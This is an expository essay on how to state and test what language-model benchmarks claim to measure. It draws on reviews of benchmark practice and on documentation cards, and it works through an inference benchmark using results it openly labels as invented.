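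Another difficulty is that the model plays with a copy of itself. A good human describer thinks about what the guesser is likely to know. A model describing a word to its own copy can rely on associations the two share, even ones that would seem odd to anyone else, so it might get a high score without taking into account what its partner knows. Mixed pairs in 2023 showed how much the partner matters. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 played Taboo together, the quality of their completed games was 94 with one assignment of roles and 63 with the other. A single score for a model playing with its own copy doesn't show such differences. Schlangen considers play with people the most informative kind of evaluation, and the current software allows it, but the published rankings come from models playing with copies of themselves.

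The transfer study helps with this problem by splitting two-player games by role. Its two families of games also lead to a prediction that could easily fail. If "verbal" names an ability that models have, training a model to give clues in Taboo should improve it more at other word games than at grid games. If it improved equally at both, the cause would more likely be something all the games share, such as following the Game Master's instructions.

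## How to state a benchmark's commitments and check them

Schlangen wrote down his account of what his games require, so critics can test it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to find out how often other benchmark designers do the same.

### What designers report now

The reviewers started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language research. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discarded most of the articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand. For each benchmark they kept, an expert recorded what the designers wanted to measure, what task they set, how they scored it and what they concluded.

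| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The first two figures are less reassuring than they look, because almost half of the definitions were for concepts with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. The standard for evidence was also low: designers only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. The statistical tests in the last row mostly address whether one model really did better than another, so a benchmark could pass them and still measure the wrong thing.

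The percentages are approximate. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their average agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give. For a yes/no question, that means agreeing on about 76% of the papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. But Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues formed a similar impression after reading about 110 critiques of benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, they write that many, if not most, papers introducing a benchmark never discuss the assumptions behind it.

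Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Designers should define what they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and separate the target from other demands, such as producing answers in a special format. They should choose items that represent the task, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have already seen the items. After testing models, they should report how uncertain the scores are, study the mistakes, and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does.

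Some of this advice is easy to neglect when the data look suitable. AIME is a mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with large, awkward numbers. Studying a model's mistakes can reveal a different fault. If it fails word problems mostly because it misreads them, the benchmark is partly measuring reading comprehension.

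Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Its designers said it was useful for probing informal reasoning and its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, much as Zhou and colleagues rated demands. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that its designers should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

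### Forms for writing the assumptions down

Several groups have designed documents for recording what a benchmark assumes. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues made theirs, the Theory Trace Card, for tests of social abilities. It has four fields:

- the theory of the ability, with the components it distinguishes
- the components that the test exercises
- the task and the scoring rule
- what a score is evidence for, and its limits

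In Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' example, a model reads a short description of a person's situation and picks their emotion from a fixed list. The theory on the card divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, keeping them apart from one's own, taking the other person's perspective, and regulating one's emotions. The second field, which lists the parts tested, includes only perspective-taking. Comparing the two lists shows that a perfect score would not justify calling the model empathetic. None of the other documents sets out the parts of an ability and the parts tested so plainly.

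Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, who designed the card, go too far in claiming that measurement without an explicit theory is groundless. They argue that without one, nobody has a principled way to say what a score represents or how far it should generalise. But they also hold that every test of a social ability relies on some theory, stated or not. If the unstated theory is right, the score has grounds, although readers cannot check them. The team also filled in cards for five existing benchmarks without changing an item or a score, which suggests that benchmark designers or critics can often supply the grounds for a narrower claim afterwards.

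The researchers' opening example doesn't establish the strong claim either. In 2023 the National Eating Disorder Association withdrew Tessa, a helpline chatbot, after it gave people weight-loss advice. The failure was serious, but they don't connect it to any benchmark score, so it can't show how the lack of a theory affects a benchmark.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design, a method from educational testing, to benchmarks. Designers first say which systems they want to test, who will use the results, and for what. They then describe their choices about the ability to be tested, the pool of items, the instructions or training a system receives, the selection of items for the final test, and the scoring. They justify each choice and give evidence that the justification is correct. The worksheet for this process has 20 questions.

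Unlike other worksheets, this one requires evidence for every choice, and designers meet this requirement least often. Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known benchmarks, using only the papers that introduced them. SuperGLUE's designers said that one of its tasks tests causal reasoning, but did not explain how causal reasoning contributes to general language understanding. HELM, a large collection of tests, uses BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users, to measure social bias, among other things. Liu and colleagues found no argument that answers to such questions reveal bias.

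*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), which compares statistical theories of ability, also proposes an Evaluation Card. Evaluators would use it to state what a higher score means, whether the items call on different skills, and which conditions they varied or held fixed. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson averaged over different wordings of the questions but kept the sampling settings constant and started every test without an earlier conversation. A reader who knows this will be careful about applying the results to an hour-long chat.

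Jo and Wilson also ask evaluators to analyse the same answers under a second plausible theory of ability and report whether the conclusion changes. The other documents do not include this step. Kearns, who worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, similarly argues that talk of construct validity will help only if researchers apply formal models of measurement to their results.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim somebody wants to make, instead of from the benchmark. It first classifies the claim as being about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot, and then works out what evidence the claim needs. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

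| Claim about a model with a high GPQA score | Main evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The questions cover these subjects well, and the result holds in other settings |
| It can answer specialised science questions in general | GPQA scores also predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams |
| It can reason | GPQA scores go along with other tests of reasoning, and do not just reflect memorised knowledge |

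With this approach, people can still use an imperfect benchmark by claiming less, and some claims don't require a settled construct. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on linear algebra textbook problems, a teacher can use them to make that prediction without knowing whether they reflect mathematical reasoning. But Salaudeen and colleagues want a nomological network to support the claim about reasoning, and they say nobody has yet worked one out for AI. They also ask what would happen if people acted on the claim. An employer who took a GPQA score as proof of general reasoning might replace scientists with a system that is good only at multiple-choice questions.

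### Four commitments in one sentence

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI, the entailment dataset in which other researchers later found shortcuts. They thought inference was a good benchmark task because it requires little beyond a thorough grasp of what sentences mean. They wrote that "a model must handle phenomena like lexical entailment, quantification, coreference", as well as tense, belief, ambiguity and modality, which covers words such as "should". Lexical entailment is an inference from one word to another, such as from "dog" to "animal".

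The claim that a model "must" handle phenomena such as quantification leaves open what score requires it. If the label of even one item depends on the word "every", a perfect score requires handling quantification. Read this way, the claim is almost impossible to refute, but it is of little use for interpreting a score of 90%. It would be more useful to claim that a good score requires handling quantification, but that could easily be false. If quantifiers decide the label of 4% of the items, a system that guesses on all of those items loses fewer than three percentage points on average.

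Williams and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the useful reading. One of the models they trained represents a sentence by adding up numerical representations of its words, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" come out the same. This model scored 64.8%, compared with 72.3% for the best model and 36.5% for always giving the most common label. Syntactic ambiguity is on the list of things a model must handle, yet this one got nearly four fifths of the way from the baseline to the best score without any information about word order.

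Counting the items that contain a quantifier would not show how many of them test understanding of quantifiers, because an item's label may not depend on the quantifier. In one MultiNLI pair, sentence A says that children who tend their gardens have a new appreciation of the land, and sentence B says "All of the children love working in their gardens." All four annotators who checked the pair agreed that B might or might not be true. They might well have said the same if B had begun with "Some".

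Someone who wants to use an inference score as evidence of language understanding has to make at least four commitments:

- **Both sentences matter.** A system has to relate B to A to get a good score.
- **Quantifiers matter.** A system has to work out what words such as "every" and "some" imply to get a good score.
- **The pairs represent the task.** A system that does well on these pairs would also do well on pairs that people had collected in another way.
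- **The score reflects language understanding.** It does not just measure how good a model is at tests in general.

Each of the other phenomena, including coreference and tense, would need its own commitment, like the one for quantifiers. The word "like" in the original sentence also leaves the list of phenomena open, so a designer should give the complete list.

### Filling in the card

Suppose a research team wants to make the same claim about today's general-purpose models. These models may have seen MultiNLI in training, so the team collects 3,000 new pairs by the same method, with crowd workers writing a sentence B for each label. Four other workers then label each pair again, and the team uses the majority label.

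The team's card has the fields of the Theory Trace Card. It adds the intended use from Liu and colleagues, the claim from Salaudeen and colleagues, and the test conditions from Jo and Wilson.

| Field | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Researchers compare general-purpose models. Nobody should use the score to decide whether a model can check contracts |
| Claim | A model with a high score can work out what follows from a short English text, including when the answer depends on a quantifier |
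| Theory | What a sentence means depends on its words and how they combine. Quantifiers determine which conclusions it allows |
| Components in the theory | Lexical entailment, quantification, coreference, tense, belief, modality, ambiguity |
| Components with a separate test | Quantification |
| Task and scoring | The model reads A and B and picks "follows", "might be true" or "contradicts". The score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the majority of annotators |
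| Conditions | Five wordings of the instructions, averaged; the same sampling settings throughout; no earlier conversation |
| Inference and limits | Scores are evidence about short English texts, not long documents or conversations. Knowledge of the world counts as part of the ability |

The last entry follows from the workers' instructions. Williams and colleagues told them to write their sentences using the description "and what you know about the world". A team that wanted to measure inference without such knowledge would have to change those instructions.

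Filling in the card has already shown that the team has a separate test for only one of the theory's seven components, so it cannot say anything specific about the other six.

### Predictions and invented results

The team now derives a prediction from each commitment and publishes it, with a numerical threshold, before testing any model. To check that both sentences matter, it trains a model on only sentence B from other pairs the same workers wrote. Always picking the same label would be right about a third of the time, and the team predicts that this model will score below 40%.

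For quantifiers, the team writes 150 matched pairs of items. In one pair, sentence B is "The oldest guest had breakfast." Sentence A is "Every guest had breakfast" in one item and "Some guests had breakfast" in the other. B follows from the first version of A, but may or may not be true given the second. A model that ignores the quantifier gives the same answer twice and gets one wrong, so the team counts a pair as correct only if both answers are.

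A model could also fail these items for another reason, such as unfamiliar wording, so the team writes 150 control pairs in which something other than a quantifier changes. For example, sentence A might say in one version that the oldest guest had breakfast at eight, and in the other that the youngest did. The team predicts that every model scoring above 85% on the main benchmark will get at least 80% of the quantifier pairs right.

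The second dataset must differ from the first in both its content and how people made it. SNLI would be a poor choice because Williams and colleagues copied its method, so the two datasets may contain the same clues. The team instead takes A and B from two news reports on the same event and asks annotators how A and B are related. Nobody writes a sentence to fit a label, which removes the main source of clues. The team predicts that a model's score will differ by at most ten points between the two datasets, and that Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings of the models will be at least 0.8.

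For the last commitment, the team gives 40 models a related test of questions about short stories and an unrelated test of arithmetic with long numbers. It predicts that, after adjusting for the computing power used to train each model, the correlation of inference scores with story scores will be at least 0.2 higher than their correlation with arithmetic scores. Such checks can give surprising results for real benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that Burnell and colleagues found scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, to be more closely tied to a reasoning factor than to a bias factor.

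All the results below are invented. The first result is the score of the model trained on B alone, and the rankings and correlations cover all 40 models. The rest are for one general-purpose model that scores 90% on the main benchmark.

| Commitment | Prediction | Invented result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences matter | Below 40% from B alone | 50% | Weakens it |
| Quantifiers matter | At least 80% of quantifier pairs right | 58%, with 83% of control pairs right | Refutes it for this benchmark |
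| The pairs represent the task | Within ten points, and $\tau$ of at least 0.8 | 84%, and $\tau$ of 0.82 | Supports it |
| The score reflects language understanding | Correlation with stories at least 0.2 higher than with arithmetic | 0.60 with stories, 0.55 with arithmetic | Leaves it almost untouched |

The model trained on B alone gets half of the main items right, so a model could earn much of a high score without comparing the sentences. Some of the B-only model's success may be legitimate, because the card includes world knowledge in the ability. To see how much the clues matter, the team splits the items as Gururangan and colleagues did. The model that scored 90% gets 95% of the items that can be solved from B alone and 85% of the others. The 85% is a safer estimate of how well it relates two sentences, though perhaps slightly low.

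A model trained only on the B sentences of the news dataset scores just 36%, so the dataset contains few clues, and the 90% model still scores 84% on it. Two different ways of removing the clues therefore give nearly the same score. This agreement is stronger evidence for the commitment about representing the task than the ranking is, because even tests of different abilities often rank models alike. If the score on the news dataset had dropped to 55%, the team would have had to say that its results apply only to pairs that crowd workers write.

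The model fails many more quantifier pairs than control pairs, and with 150 of each, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. It evidently reached 90% without handling quantifiers reliably. The team then finds that quantifiers decide the label of only 4% of the main benchmark's items, which explains how the model could score so high.

A good result on the quantifier pairs would have shown only that this model can handle quantifiers, not that a high score on the main benchmark requires it. To support the second claim, the team would need to test many models and find none that does well on the main benchmark but badly on the quantifier pairs, since a single such model would refute it.

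The difference between the two correlations is 0.05, well below the predicted 0.2. But with 40 models and a correlation of about 0.5 between the two other tests, the uncertainty is about 0.24 in either direction, so the true difference could be negative or could be 0.2 or more. The team has learned very little about this commitment and should not report the result as a failure.

With more models, a small difference would count against the commitment, but it would not show what was wrong. The story test might be poor, or understanding sentences and doing arithmetic might really be correlated in language models. Freiesleben's procedure faces the same Duhem–Quine difficulty.

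### Rewording the claim

Given these results, the team can no longer say that a model must handle lexical entailment, quantification and coreference to do well. It could write that the model correctly judges how two short English texts are related in about 85% of cases in which the second text alone gives no clue to the answer. It should add that a high score is not evidence of handling quantifiers, and that the team has not tested coreference or the other phenomena separately. Until it has better evidence from the correlations, it should describe the result as skill at judging inferences rather than the broader "language understanding".

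The new claim is less impressive but more useful. Readers choosing a model to compare news reports get a relevant figure, and those who need a model to apply a rule about "every employee" can see that they need to test for that separately.

The team could also keep the original claim and change the benchmark. If it added quantifier items until they made up 30% of the test, a model that guessed on them would lose about 20 points, so a high score would require some skill with quantifiers. But this would be a new benchmark, so the team would have to repeat all the checks with new items. It would also have to justify the 30%, a far larger share than in the original pairs, because a test of everyday inference, unlike a test of quantification, has to resemble ordinary text.

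### What a card leaves open

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that stating a theory does not make it accurate. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could have filled in their card with a clear theory, complete components and careful measurements. They add that the card cannot show whether a theory of human abilities is suitable for machines. In the inference example, the four checks would be little help in determining whether the majority of annotators had chosen the right labels, because most of the checks use such labels.

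Two people can also fill in the same card differently. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues say this is useful because it exposes hidden disagreements. Their own cards show how the choice of theory can vary. For the imaginary empathy test, they used a theory with four components. For EmpatheticDialogues, an existing benchmark, they used a different theory, whose three components are appraising the other person's situation, feeling an emotion on their behalf, and compassion. They explain that they picked the closest theory because the benchmark's designers had not named one.

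That card lists appraisal and compassion as the components tested, but its conclusion is that performance supports "cognitive empathy", which is not on that list. Another researcher might reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from the same four fields, but such disagreement is informative only if somebody publishes a second card. In practice, a benchmark would probably have only the card its designers wrote, and they have an interest in interpreting results generously. Critics could help by filling in cards for benchmarks they distrust, as Liu and colleagues did with their worksheet.

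Liu and colleagues also warn that designers may treat a document as a checklist. A designer can easily write "tests reasoning" in one field and "may not generalise" in another without thinking about either. Predictions with thresholds make this harder, provided designers publish them before seeing the results.

Little evidence shows that documents like these change what designers do. Model cards, which describe an AI model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset, are older and far better known. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the papers proposing them have more than 2,000 citations each, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has adopted model cards. It also cites studies that found such documents are often inconsistent or incomplete. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*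 (2026), model cards mostly cover a model's details, training data and intended use, and are weak on its limitations and how its developers evaluated it. Wide adoption evidently did not lead people to fill in the parts that matter most for interpreting a score.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, write that most documents for reporting evaluations "remain proposals on paper". Their system is separate from Jo and Wilson's card, despite the name, and it gathers existing information about evaluations automatically because designers seldom adopt forms that they have to complete by hand. When the group applied it to 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information they looked for, and none had a link to a plan that its designers had registered in advance.

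Those figures probably exaggerate how little designers write down. The system takes definitions and intended uses from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry there. The other 424 therefore lacked that information in the system, even if their designers had published it. Bean and colleagues read benchmark papers themselves and found a definition in 78.2% of them. The missing plans are also weak evidence of what designers do, since they may have registered plans without supplying links to a new system.

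*CRAwLeR* (2026), a legal text retrieval benchmark that accounts for references between texts, uses the recommendations by Bean and colleagues to define what it measures and to criticise earlier benchmarks. This one example cannot show that the recommendations improved the benchmark, partly because designers who already care about validity are the most likely to follow them.

None of the four groups that wrote the documents measured whether using them leads to better benchmarks or more careful conclusions, and Liu and colleagues leave such studies to future work. Researchers could repeat the review of 445 benchmarks in a few years, using its figures as a baseline for papers up to 2024. An experiment would be more convincing. A conference could require a card with a random half of new benchmark submissions, remove the cards before review, and ask experts whether each paper's conclusions go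 beyond its evidence.
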